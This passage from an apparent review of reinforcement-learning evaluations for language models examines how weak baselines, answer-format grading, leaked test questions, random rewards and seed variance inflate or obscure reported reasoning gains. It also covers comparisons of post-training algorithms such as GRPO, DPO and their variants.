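Re-testing can weaken criticism of models as well as praise. Some researchers had argued that training for reasoning causes diversity collapse, in which a model's answers become less varied, so that pass@1 rises while pass@k falls. A model that always follows the same line of reasoning answers more reliably when that line is right, but gains little from further attempts when it is wrong. Hochlehnert and colleagues looked for this effect by comparing four trained models with their baselines at one, five and ten attempts.

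| Change from the baseline (points) | Test | Pass@1 | Pass@5 | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | AIME'24 | +9.0 | +0.6 | +0.2 |
| DeepScaleR | AIME'25 | +4.4 | +3.6 | +2.2 |
| DeepScaleR | AMC'23 | +6.1 | −1.8 | −1.7 |
| II-Thought | AIME'24 | +2.5 | −3.5 | −3.6 |
| II-Thought | AIME'25 | +0.8 | +0.5 | +1.2 |
| II-Thought | AMC'23 | +6.3 | +0.7 | +0.2 |
| s1.1-7B | AIME'24 | +5.7 | +10.9 | +13.5 |
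| s1.1-7B | AIME'25 | +11.9 | +10.5 | +10.4 |
| s1.1-7B | AMC'23 | +5.8 | +9.6 | +9.7 |

Open-RS3, the fourth model, changed by no more than 1.5 points anywhere. The team found no consistent collapse, since pass@5 and pass@10 mostly rose or stayed level. They add that pass@k fell only where pass@1 also fell, but in their own results, DeepScaleR on AMC'23 and II-Thought on AIME'24 both rose at pass@1 and fell at pass@5 and pass@10.

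This test therefore did not replicate the strong claim that models trained with reinforcement learning become worse than their baselines once both have several attempts. The data fit a weaker claim well, that the trained models' lead shrinks with more attempts. Most of the gains that DeepScaleR and II-Thought made at one attempt had disappeared by the tenth, while those of s1.1, which learned from a stronger model's solutions, stayed level or grew. On AMC'23, the gap may have narrowed partly because all of these models solve most questions within ten attempts. Ten attempts are also few for testing the strong claim, because a baseline that rarely finds the right reasoning may need hundreds to catch up.

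Estimates of these gains can also be imprecise. The table lists DeepScaleR's pass@1 gain on AIME'25 as 4.4 points, but the same paper's main results list it as 8.0. Tu and colleagues later found 6.5.

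## Weak baselines and leaked test questions, 2025 to 2026

The largest reinforcement learning gains in the 2025 re-tests came from training base models, which are also the hardest models to score fairly. A base model can solve a problem and still be marked wrong because its answer is in the wrong format. The web pages it was trained on may also have included the test questions. In either case, a team can count the scores correctly and still report a gain that has little to do with better reasoning.

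### How a low baseline becomes a gain

Programs that grade mathematics tests usually look for the final answer inside the typesetting command \boxed{}. If a baseline model gives a correct answer in an ordinary sentence, the program may miss it and score the model too low. Short output limits and unsuitable temperatures or prompts, which changed scores so much in the re-tests, can also lower a baseline.

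Suppose a model solves 64% of the problems, but the program can read only 77% of its answers. The score is then 0.64 × 0.77, or 49%. Reinforcement learning rewards only answers that the program can read, so the model soon learns to put its answers in the box. If it learns nothing else, its score rises to 64%, a gain of 15 points. A better prompt or a more tolerant marking program would have produced the same gain without training.

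Weak baselines are common in other fields too. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) cites a review of 76 papers that claimed machine learning could solve certain equations faster than standard numerical methods. Sixty of those papers made the standard methods look worse than they were.

### Seven papers and their starting scores

In May 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning. They compared each paper's baseline score for the untrained model with scores for the same model in Alibaba's own publications or in the re-evaluation by Hochlehnert and colleagues, which Prabhu had also worked on. The papers' baselines were often much lower, and in several cases the untrained model scored higher elsewhere than the trained model did in the paper. Chandak and colleagues only compared published numbers, although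 Stoltz and colleagues describe their work as a failed attempt to replicate the seven papers.

Baobao Algorithm Notes' *Do Recent LLM-RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?* summarises the objections to each paper. Two of the papers used the model's own certainty as the reward. In *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, the base model failed to follow the answer format on GSM8K, and with the usual boxed-answer format it scored higher than the trained model. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* tested its base model without worked examples. Alibaba's published score for that model, measured with examples, was at least as high as the score after training.

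In two other papers, the complaint was about temperature. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization*, which trained models to make less uncertain predictions, had used a very low temperature. *Reinforcing General Reasoners without Verifiers*, which replaced the marking program with the probability of the reference answer, had used a temperature of 0, which Qwen3's documentation advises against. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, which rewarded agreement with the model's own majority answer, reported starting scores well below those measured elsewhere. The last two papers, one on training with a single example and the other on random rewards, had reported the most surprising results.

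The objections differ in strength. If an untrained model beats the trained one, there is no gain to attribute to training. Testing the baseline at a poor temperature understates its score but doesn't rule out a gain, since the trained model might also improve at a better temperature. Chandak and colleagues concede that it is not entirely fair to compare a trained model tested without examples with a base model that received some, but they argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat a few examples in the prompt, which require no training.

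*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reported that training on one problem raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 36.0% to 73.6% on MATH-500. Training on 1,209 problems gave the same score. Many different problems worked as the single example, including one about wind on a sail whose listed answer, 12.8, was slightly wrong. The untrained model gave the more accurate 12.7 in 58% of its attempts.

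According to the Baobao summary, the baseline was weakened by a temperature of around 0.1 and a test procedure that differed between the two models. However, the paper describes a single procedure, using Alibaba's own evaluation program, with a temperature of 0 on MATH-500. The objection about format is better founded, and Wang, Yang and colleagues measured the effect themselves. An earlier version of the abstract gave only the total gain. The published version adds that 8.6 of the 37.6 points, or 23% of the gain, were "beyond format correction". Across six tests, the figure was 7.0 of 18.1 points, or 39%. They also found that format accounted for a similarly large part of the gain from training on the full set of problems, so the effect was not specific to training on one problem.

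### Random rewards on MATH-500

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that carried little or no information about the right answer. In the most extreme version, every answer had a 50% chance of a reward, regardless of its content. Accuracy on MATH-500 still rose by 21.4 points, from 49.4% to 70.8%. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points.

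Hochlehnert and colleagues had measured the same untrained model at 64.3%. A reader questioned that figure because Alibaba's paper gives 55.4%. The critics replied that Alibaba had used the full MATH collection rather than the 500-question subset, MATH-500. Two other research teams had reported 63.6% and 64.8% on MATH-500. The next table recalculates each gain using the trained models' published scores and a baseline of 64.3%.

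| Reward during training | Reported gain | Score after training | Gain over 64.3% | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 | 78.5 | 14.2 | 0.49 |
| The model's own majority answer | 27.1 | 76.5 | 12.2 | 0.45 |
| Correct answer to a single problem | 26.0 | 75.4 | 11.1 | 0.43 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 | 73.5 | 9.2 | 0.38 |
| Random | 21.4 | 70.8 | 6.5 | 0.30 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 | 63.2 | −1.1 | −0.08 |

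Rewarding the model for using a box brought its score to 63.2%, almost exactly what other teams had measured without training. This is what one would expect if the reward taught only the format. The remaining 6.5-point gain from random rewards barely exceeds the 95% margin of about 6 points for comparing two separate scores on 500 questions.

The baseline also changes how surprising the paper's result looks. Random rewards achieved 74% of the gain from correct rewards when measured from a baseline of 49.4%, but 46% when measured from 64.3%. The gap between the two trained models is 7.7 points with either baseline.

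### Would a better setup also lift the trained model?

The table combines scores from different test setups. In an online discussion of the critique, a reader objected that a better setup might add 15 points to every score, before and after training, and leave the gains unchanged. A fair check would test both models the same way. Chandak and colleagues agreed, but said that as far as they knew, the papers' trained models had not been released.

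A uniform rise of 15 points is unlikely because it would put the model trained on random rewards at about 86%, above the 82.9% that Hochlehnert and colleagues measured for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version, which was trained much more thoroughly. A smaller rise is possible, so the true gain from random rewards is probably between 6.5 and 21.4 points, and closer to the lower figure.

Shao and colleagues' own experiments with prompts point the same way. When they made the untrained model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python", its score went from 49.4% to 64.4%. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the Spurious Rewards team reported an odder result. Placeholder text of the kind designers use to fill an empty page, put in the prompt with the question, added 19.4 points. This brings the untrained model to 68.8%, only 2 points below the model trained on random rewards.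 (The team seems to have singled out this prompt for its high score, so luck may have helped a little.)

The team maintains that its findings hold across several prompts. The same post links to its trained models, so the missing re-evaluation became possible soon after the dispute began. The closest substitute is a retraining in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which repeated the experiment with the same setup and again found large gains from random rewards. It also found that Alibaba's chat format substantially lowered the untrained model's score. Without that format, the untrained model did about as well as the trained models eventually did with it.

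This supports the critics, but it doesn't completely answer the reader's objection. Wu and colleagues used the chat format throughout when they measured the training curves, so removing it may also have raised the trained model's score.

In February 2026 Shao and colleagues revised their abstract, which had originally suggested that training was bringing out useful reasoning learned earlier. They kept the gains of 21.4 and 29.1 points but now warn that gains from random rewards on Qwen models "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". The dispute is now mostly about why the scores rose.

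### How noise can train a model

Random rewards can change a model's behavior because of a safety limit in GRPO called clipping. Without clipping, the rewards should cancel out, because an answer is as likely to be pushed up as down. In each round of training, the algorithm stops pushing a word's probability once it has moved more than 20% from its old value. A word with a probability of 2% reaches the upper limit at 2.4%, but for a word at 85% the limit would be 102%, which is impossible to reach. The upper limit therefore restricts rare words but not common ones, so over many rounds the model increasingly favors what it already did most often.

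When Shao and colleagues removed the clipping to check this, random rewards gave no improvement on average, though a few runs improved by luck. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found the same bias in a simple choice between two equally good options. GRPO drifted towards the option that was more likely at the start, while REINFORCE, an older, simpler algorithm, did not.

Whether the drift raises the score depends on the habit it strengthens. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 answers, although it had no way to run it. With code it was right 60.9% of the time, and without code 28.0%. Random rewards raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, that change alone would have lifted the score to

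0.956 × 60.9 + 0.044 × 28.0 ≈ 59.5

which is nearly half of the reported gain.

Other models had no such habit to strengthen, or a harmful one. Llama models wrote no code. A fine-tuned version of OLMo2-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, wrote it in 98% of its answers but was right only 21% of the time when it did, against 40% when it did not. Random rewards nearly always failed on these models. Shao and colleagues also tried training on a single example with other model families, and saw few gains outside Qwen. Wang, Yang and colleagues had reported an improvement for one Llama model, so the result is not confined to Qwen, but it travels poorly. (Yiping Wang worked on both papers, so this was not a wholly independent check.)

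### Completing a question from its first half

Wu and colleagues proposed a different explanation, that Qwen's training data had included the test questions. Leaked questions can help the baseline as much as the trained model. They inflate the gain if the baseline has memorized the answers but often fails to produce them in readable form, and further training makes it do so.

Alibaba's training data is not public, so the researchers tested for leaks indirectly with a partial-prompt probe. They gave the model the first part of a question, let it continue with the most likely words, and checked whether it reproduced the rest of the question exactly and whether its continuation contained the correct answer.

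One MATH-500 problem is to find how many whole numbers n above 1 make 2<sup>24</sup> a perfect nth power. Given only the first 40% of the problem's text, which does not mention 2<sup>24</sup>, Qwen2.5-7B reproduced the rest word for word and gave the correct answer, 7. Llama-3.1-8B generated a different question about divisors.

| Exact completions from the first 60% (%) | Questions | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
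|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0.0 |
| AIME'24 | 30 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| AIME'25 | 30 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Minerva | 272 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 100 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

AIME'25 and this edition of LiveMathBench appeared after Qwen2.5, and neither Qwen model could complete the text of a single question from them. The MATH-500 figure is very hard to explain without some form of leak, since a model cannot deduce a question's exact wording from its opening.

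Tu and colleagues gave models the first 80% of each question and checked their answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 58.0% of the MATH-500 questions correctly and none of those from AIME'25. Wu and colleagues had got 63.8% on MATH-500 from the same share of the text. The newer Qwen3-14B-Base answered 58.2% of the MATH-500 questions correctly and also none from AIME'25. As a control, Tu and colleagues used SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 12.5% of these questions exactly and a Llama model completed 19.9%, so Qwen is not simply better at guessing how a sentence ends.

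The contrast between 58% and zero still overstates the evidence that the questions leaked. In tests by Hochlehnert and colleagues, the untrained model solved only 8.7% of AIME'25, or two to three questions out of 30, when given the whole question. With part of the text missing, it would probably have scored close to zero even if every question had leaked. Some MATH-500 questions can be solved without their last fifth. One asks for the distance between two points and ends with an instruction to write the answer in simplest radical form, so a model can solve it from the first 80% of the text without having memorized it. Exact completions from 40% or 60% of the text are better evidence of a leak, because they require no mathematics and very little of the wording can be guessed.

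A negative result proves less than a positive one because the probe can miss a question that the model saw translated or reworded. As Tu and colleagues point out, the probe also cannot establish what the training data contained. A positive result shows that the model has seen the question, but not that its answer depends on having seen it. Shao and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B remained accurate when they changed the numbers in common benchmark problems, which a memorised answer could not explain.

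### Problems that nobody could have memorised

To test random rewards without leaked questions, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates arithmetic problems. Each problem is a calculation of 1 to 20 steps using whole numbers up to 100 and fractions, squares and cubes made from them. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 five-step problems and, separately, on 700 ten-step problems, keeping another 300 of each length for testing.

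The answers often have many decimal places, so the usual all-or-nothing reward would almost never have been paid. They used a graded one instead:

r = 1 − 0.5 · min( |a − b|, 1 ) − 0.5 · min( |a − b| / |b|, 1 )

where a is the model's answer and b the correct one (the original formula adds a tiny constant to avoid division by zero). For a correct answer of 100, a reply of 100.5 earns about 0.75.

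Rewarding correct answers steadily improved the model. Random rewards and rewards for wrong answers gave small, unstable gains that faded as the problems grew from 5 steps to 10, and a reward that punished correct answers severely degraded the model's performance. Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination, rather than strong mathematical ability, explains the random-reward gains on MATH-500.

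The first half of that conclusion is stronger than the experiment allows. Besides being new, the arithmetic problems differ from MATH-500 in that they contain no story to interpret and are scored on closeness instead of a correct answer, and code that the model cannot run is of little use for their long decimals. Any of these differences could have removed the benefit of random rewards. Wu and colleagues also cite as evidence of recall that the model's MATH-500 answers changed much less during training than its answers to the arithmetic problems. But a model may repeat standard solutions to well-known types of problem without having memorised the particular question.

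The 2024 and 2025 AIME questions allow a closer comparison because they are of the same kind. In Shao and colleagues' tests, random rewards and rewards for wrong answers each added 10.2 points on AIME'24. On AIME'25, every reward other than the correct one changed scores by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, while correct rewards kept a clear advantage. With only 30 questions a year, this is suggestive at best, but it fits leaked questions better than a general improvement in reasoning.

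Later work has not settled the question. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the effect to particular layers of the network, which it describes as the place where training switches the model from reasoning to recall. However, it counts a question as leaked whenever the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. This would include questions the model could always solve but had answered in the wrong format, so the study assumes part of what it sets out to show. By contrast, Chen et al. (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, offer a mathematical model of why random rewards can help even without contamination. They agree that clipping makes the language model more certain of its answers, but find that added certainty is not enough to improve them.

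Leaked questions probably do not explain the gains from ordinary reinforcement learning either. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the text of almost none of the Minerva questions, yet three models trained from it scored 13 to 18 points higher on Minerva in the common re-test. Format may explain much of that improvement.

### Better use of old ability, or new ability

If a gain survives a proper baseline and fresh questions, the model may have learned to solve problems it could not solve before, or it may now reliably solve problems it used to solve only occasionally. Researchers try to distinguish these cases with pass@k, which measures how often at least one of k attempts is correct. If the untrained model catches up when both models get many attempts, it could already solve those problems.

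The curves can even cross, as a hypothetical test shows. On half of the questions, training raises the chance of success per attempt from 30% to 80%. On the other half, it lowers the chance from 2% to zero because the model has abandoned the unusual approach that sometimes worked.

| Attempts per question | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 40% |
| 8 | 55% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% |

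Yue and colleagues made this case against reinforcement learning in 2025. According to Tu and colleagues' summary of the evidence, base models often narrow or close the gap with trained models when both get the same number of attempts. Hochlehnert and colleagues had also seen the trained models' leads shrink, though they tested only up to ten attempts.

The gain at one attempt is useful even if Yue and colleagues are right, because someone who asks a model a question usually wants one answer and has no way to pick out the right one among 100.

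At high values of k, a model can get the right answer by guessing. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses would include the right one 63% of the time. Some researchers therefore count an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. Tu and colleagues report that this stricter count often shows larger gains from reinforcement learning, which suggests that some of the base models' successes at high k were lucky.

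The best-known evidence for new ability comes from ProRL, the long training method behind Nvidia's Nemotron-Research-1.5B. ProRL repeatedly resets the reference model that limits how far training can stray. Its developers report solutions that the starting model did not produce however often they sampled it, with the largest gains where that model had been weakest. The re-test by Tu and colleagues averaged single attempts, so it confirms that Nemotron-Research-1.5B improved but not that it can solve problems the starting model never could. That is hard to prove by sampling, because if the starting model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, 256 attempts will miss the solution 77% of the time.

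On Wu and colleagues' arithmetic problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with correct rewards earned a higher reward than the best of its 16 attempts before training, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct never did. Although 16 attempts is a weak baseline, Qwen's gain cannot come from memorised questions. Wu and colleagues think Qwen combined single steps it could already do into longer calculations, and whether that counts as a new ability depends partly on the definition.

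A score that counts all correct answers can also rise just because a model guesses more. Tu and colleagues compared models on factual questions that they could decline to answer. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct left 2,492 questions unanswered, while a reinforcement-learning model of the same size left only 63. On the questions both attempted, their accuracy was nearly the same (17.4% and 17.1%). DeepSeek-R1 also left fewer questions unanswered than its predecessor DeepSeek-V3 (81 against 480), but its accuracy on the questions both attempted was higher (34.6% against 27.5%), so guessing more was not the only change.

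Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage or Method?*, offer a way to reconcile the two camps. They used a model's pass@k before any reinforcement learning to measure how well it was suited to a task. Where the model was already well suited, training on a single example or even with wrong rewards could bring out its ability. On unfamiliar tasks these shortcuts failed, but ordinary training with correct rewards could still succeed.

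## Retraining competing methods under identical conditions, 2025 to 2026

A released model can pass a re-test and still come from a lucky training run. For example, *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) compares two versions of GRPO, Sign and DrGRPO, each trained with several seeds. Seven DrGRPO models scored between 80.9% and 82.2% on GSM8K. Four Sign models scored between 82.6% and 84.6%, and a fifth scored 93.6%. Re-testing only the fifth model would have confirmed a gain of about 12 points, but the gain in the other four runs was near 2. On MATH-500, the Sign models averaged 3 points less than the DrGRPO models.

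Retraining costs far more than re-testing, but it reveals outliers and lets one team give every competing method the same starting model, training problems and test.

### What a variant of GRPO or DPO changes

GRPO first gives each answer an advantage A relative to the rest of its group. Training then tries to increase the average, over all the tokens in those answers, of

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

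Here ρ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer, and ε is the clipping limit, usually 0.2.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons on this kind of training, describes every named variant as GRPO "with one or two axes swapped". MC-GRPO compares each reward with the group's median instead of its mean. Other variants compute ρ for a whole answer instead of each token, move the clipping limits, or change how the average treats long answers. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), DAPO, which averages over tokens, produced longer responses than GRPO, which averages over answers.

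Direct preference optimization (DPO) works from a fixed set of answer pairs, each with a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l. It measures how far training has moved the two apart, relative to a frozen copy of the starting model:

m = log( π(w) / π<sub>ref</sub>(w) ) − log( π(l) / π<sub>ref</sub>(l) )

loss = −log σ( βm )

π is the probability that the model gives an answer, π<sub>ref</sub> is the frozen copy's probability, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. With β = 0.1, the loss is 0.69 at the start, when m is zero, and 0.31 when m reaches 10. It keeps falling as m grows, but ever more slowly.

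DPO's variants mostly change this loss. IPO uses (m − 1/(2β))², which is smallest at m = 5 when β is 0.1, so the loss rises again if training separates the answers further than that. SimPO drops the frozen copy, divides each answer's log-probability by the answer's length, and sets a minimum margin γ between the two results.

### Eight algorithms at four model sizes

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared eight algorithms using a common framework called OXRL, in about 240 training runs that cost roughly $705 in computing time. All the models were instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 and were trained on GSM8K's training problems. SFT used the reference solutions, while DPO, IPO, KTO and SimPO used preferences among the model's own answers. The other three algorithms, SGRPO, GSPO and CISPO, are versions of GRPO.

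| GSM8K accuracy (%) | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | n/a | 81.4 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |
| SGRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | n/a | n/a |
| GSPO | 19.9 | 39.6 | n/a | n/a |
| CISPO | 0.2 | 5.2 | n/a | n/a |

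SimPO ranked last of the five non-GRPO methods at the three smaller sizes and first at 7B, while SFT fell from first at 1.5B and 3B to last at 7B. The 7B runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. LoRA probably did not cause the reversal, because at 3B it gave almost the same results as full training.

The marking rule matters much more. The scores above count only answers in the required format, but Li also marked some models with a rule that accepts other formats.

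| Model | Strict marking | Lenient marking |
|---|---|---|
| 3B, before training | 10.7 | 62.9 |
| 3B, SFT | 18.0 | 44.3 |
| 3B, DPO | 16.5 | 42.9 |
| 3B, SimPO | 6.9 | 40.6 |
| 7B, SFT | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| 7B, DPO | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| 7B, IPO | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| 7B, KTO | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| 7B, SimPO | 85.8 | 81.0 |

Under lenient marking, DPO comes first of five at 7B and SimPO comes fourth. SimPO's rise from worst to best therefore depends on strict marking, and Li acknowledges that format drives the reversal. At 3B, SFT gained 7 points under strict marking and lost almost 19 under lenient marking, so the same training run could support a claim of improvement or of serious damage.

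At 1.5B, the two marking rules give scores within 1.4 points of each other, so marking does not explain the differences on GSM8K, where the spread from SGRPO to SimPO is 19.3 points. When Li tested the same five methods on the 5,000 harder problems of the MATH collection, they scored between 26.5% and 27.0%, a spread of 0.54 points. Li notes that the ranking also changed, with SimPO rising to second, but a single score on this test has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the order is not meaningful. The differences on GSM8K did not carry over to harder mathematics, but this test does not show how the methods would compare after training on harder mathematics.

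### Did any variant beat plain DPO?

In a separate experiment, Li trained 1.5B-parameter models with plain DPO and 19 variants, using five seeds for each method. Plain DPO averaged 49.8% on GSM8K. The table shows the four highest-scoring variants, one near the middle and the two lowest.

| Variant | Average (%) | Difference from DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9 | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.6 | +3.9 | 0.019 |
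| SPPO | 52.6 | +2.8 | 0.052 |
| IPO | 52.4 | +2.6 | 0.061 |
| Hinge | 49.9 | +0.1 | 0.945 |
| AlphaPO | 41.7 | −8.1 | 0.020 |
| SimPO | 38.2 | −11.5 | Below 0.0001 |

With 19 comparisons, chance alone should produce about one p-value below 0.05. Li therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, lowering it to 0.0026. Only SimPO's difference from DPO met this threshold, and SimPO did worse. Li concludes that changes to the loss function are worth about 1 point and that practitioners can safely use plain DPO.

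The data are too noisy for the first half of that conclusion. Li states that five seeds gave an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 1 point. But plain DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.27 points between seeds, so the standard error of a difference between two such methods is

√( 2 × 2.27² / 5 ) ≈ 1.4 points

A true difference of 1 point would reach p < 0.05 only about one time in ten. For an 80% chance of detection, the difference must be about 4.6 points, or nearly 8 after the correction. A variant 4 points better than DPO would probably still fail the corrected test.

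ORPO's lead may be real. Its 95% interval runs from about 1.3 to 6.9 points before any correction. A real gain is also plausible because ORPO combines preference learning with ordinary SFT, which alone scored 54.4% at this size. If that explains the lead, it came mainly from the worked solutions rather than from a better way of using preferences. The study doesn't settle whether the lead is real, but rerunning only ORPO and DPO with 20 new seeds each probably would.

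The shared settings are another weakness. Every method in the main comparison used a learning rate (the size of each training step) of one millionth, which may suit some losses better than others. SimPO's settings, β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, look particularly unsuitable. With them, the preferred answer reaches the required margin only when its average token is about 150 (e<sup>5</sup>) times as likely as the rejected answer's. That is practically impossible, so training keeps widening the gap between the answers long after DPO's loss would have had little further effect. SimPO's poor scores may reflect these two settings more than the method.

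### When different seeds gave the same run

Li found a bug after completing most of the experiments. The component that orders the training examples never received the seed and always used its default of 0. Runs with supposedly different seeds were therefore identical, and DPO at 1.5B scored 51.18% all three times.

After fixing the fault, Li retrained five methods at 1.5B with three seeds each. The ranking stayed the same, but the single data order used earlier had been favourable. DPO's average fell by 2.1 points to 49.1%, and SimPO's fell by 4.8 points to 38.7%. At 3B, two DPO runs with different seeds scored 16.5% and 12.4%. Li did not rerun the 7B models, so the reversal at that size is based on effectively one training run per method.

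The fault may also affect the test of the DPO variants. Li reports that 12 of the 20 methods ended training with exactly the same loss for all five seeds, which suggests that their seeds had no effect either. Yet the standard deviation of accuracy across seeds was at least 0.6 points for every method. Identical models tested at temperature 0 should score nearly the same, so the two results are hard to reconcile, and the p-values are less reliable than they appear.

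*Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a paper on models that process images, discloses that its three runs used different random seeds but saw the training examples in the same order. The variation it reports between runs is therefore only a lower bound.

### Comparisons that tuned each method

In *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) tuned every method separately to avoid the problem of shared settings. They tried three values for each of three settings, including the learning rate, and consulted the methods' inventors about the choices. They tested 17 algorithms in more than 3,500 training runs. The top performers included several old or simple methods, such as REINFORCE and training on the best of several answers, along with DPO, IPO and GRPO. On one task, IPO worked best with a learning rate ten times as high as DPO's, a difference that Li's use of a single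 rate would not have allowed for.

These results concern summaries and helpful replies, not reasoning, and all come from one model with 2 billion parameters. The comparison was also imprecise, because a larger model judged 200 pairs of answers for each method and was right only about 70% of the time. If its errors were random, a method that truly won 60% of comparisons would appear to win 54%, and 200 pairs are too few to distinguish that from a tie.

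*Ring-Zero* (2026), from a project that trained models of up to a trillion parameters, compares GRPO with its variants DAPO, CISPO and GSPO using the same base model, data and learning rate. Rewards rose fastest with CISPO, then DAPO, then GRPO, and the faster methods were less stable. GSPO avoided one kind of instability but gave the model little incentive to reason at greater length. CISPO's success here suggests that its near-zero scores in Li's study came from a faulty setup. In Li's CISPO runs, clipping affected 73% to 85% of updates, and one monitoring measure stopped returning valid numbers.

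Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, tested whether GRPO is better than rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT), a much simpler method, when both use the same problems. In RFT, the starting model attempts each problem many times, a program discards the wrong answers, and the model trains on the correct ones. Chaudhry used Qwen3-4B-Base and computer-generated problems, each of which applies several steps to a range of whole numbers and asks for a count, sum or median. He wrote down the main predictions and the criterion for success before training. He tuned RFT over 27 runs but used an existing GRPO recipe almost unchanged.

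| Training problems | RFT | GRPO | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65.9 | 74.3 | 8.4 (4.8 to 12.1) |
| Mixed difficulty | 69.6 | 78.8 | 9.2 (4.8 to 13.7) |
| Those the model sometimes solved | 66.9 | 77.8 | 10.9 (6.7 to 15.1) |

The untrained model scored 67.3%, so RFT barely helped. On the third set, the only one of these comparisons planned in advance, GRPO led by at least 10 points in all three pairs of runs. Repeating RFT in rounds, each with new answers from the latest model, closed about 30% of that gap. Random rewards, which had raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500, lowered this model's score to 47.7% in a single run.

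This is good evidence that the choice of training method can matter, although it covers only one model and one artificial task. The gain fits the view that reinforcement learning makes existing abilities more reliable. With 64 attempts per problem, the untrained model solved 98% of a 100-problem sample, and the GRPO models solved about 96%.

The study also partly replicated Bauer and colleagues' claim that GRPO learns up to five times as efficiently from problems of mixed difficulty as from easy ones. Chaudhry's GRPO models scored 4.4 points higher when trained on mixed problems than on easy ones, but the runs varied too much for the difference to meet the criterion set in advance. On a harder test, the models trained on mixed problems scored 3 points lower, though many answers there hit the length limit.

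### How many training runs a gain requires

Several teams have also retrained their own models with different seeds. These reruns can reveal a lucky result, but they are not independent replications. They reuse the same code, tuning and test setup, so any fault in those will recur.

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) report withdrawing five conclusions they had already written down after they repeated one configuration with three seeds. They had fine-tuned a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters to reason in Greek and were comparing different training data and schedules. The three runs scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, a range of 7.7 points, which was larger than any effect they had been interpreting. In the low-scoring run, 41% of responses lacked the requested answer line, compared with 10% and 3% in the others, so part of the variation was again due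 to format.

To detect a true gain Δ at the 5% level with 90% probability, they calculate that each method needs at least

n = 2 × ( (1.96 + 1.28) × s / Δ )²

training runs, where s is the standard deviation between runs. With s at 4.4 points, they needed about 11 runs per method for their largest effect and 40 for a smaller one, which they could not afford. Three runs also give only a rough estimate of s, whose 95% interval ran from 2.3 to 27.7 points. One accuracy effect did hold up across 15 separately trained models: a second stage of training that included answers without reasoning cost 6.9 points.

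Other training gives much more consistent results. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) ran reinforcement learning on programming problems with three seeds and found standard deviations of at most about 0.5 points for a 32B model and 0.7 to 1.0 points for a 7B model. The next table applies the formula to these figures and to those from Li and from Kirouane and Petrocheilos.

| Training | Standard deviation between runs (points) | Runs per method to detect 2 points | Runs per method to detect 5 points |
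|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on code, 32B | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Reinforcement learning on code, 7B | 1.0 | 6 | 1 |
| Plain DPO, 1.5B | 2.3 | 28 | 5 |
| Fine-tuning in Greek, 35B | 4.4 | 102 | 17 |

The formula treats the standard deviation as known, so the smallest seed counts it gives are too low. Three seeds can be ample or almost useless, depending on the project, and a team cannot tell which until it has repeated at least one configuration.

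An average can also hide two very different outcomes. In *When Does Closed-Loop Curriculum Adaptation Help GRPO?* (2026), plain GRPO scored between 43% and 47% with two seeds and collapsed to 7.7% with the other two, so its average of 26.4% was far from the score of any run. A new method could beat that average by a wide margin just by not collapsing, even if it never outscored a successful run of plain GRPO. Avoiding collapse is still useful to someone who can train only once, but it isn't an improvement in reasoning.

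### Gains that held when authors retrained their own methods

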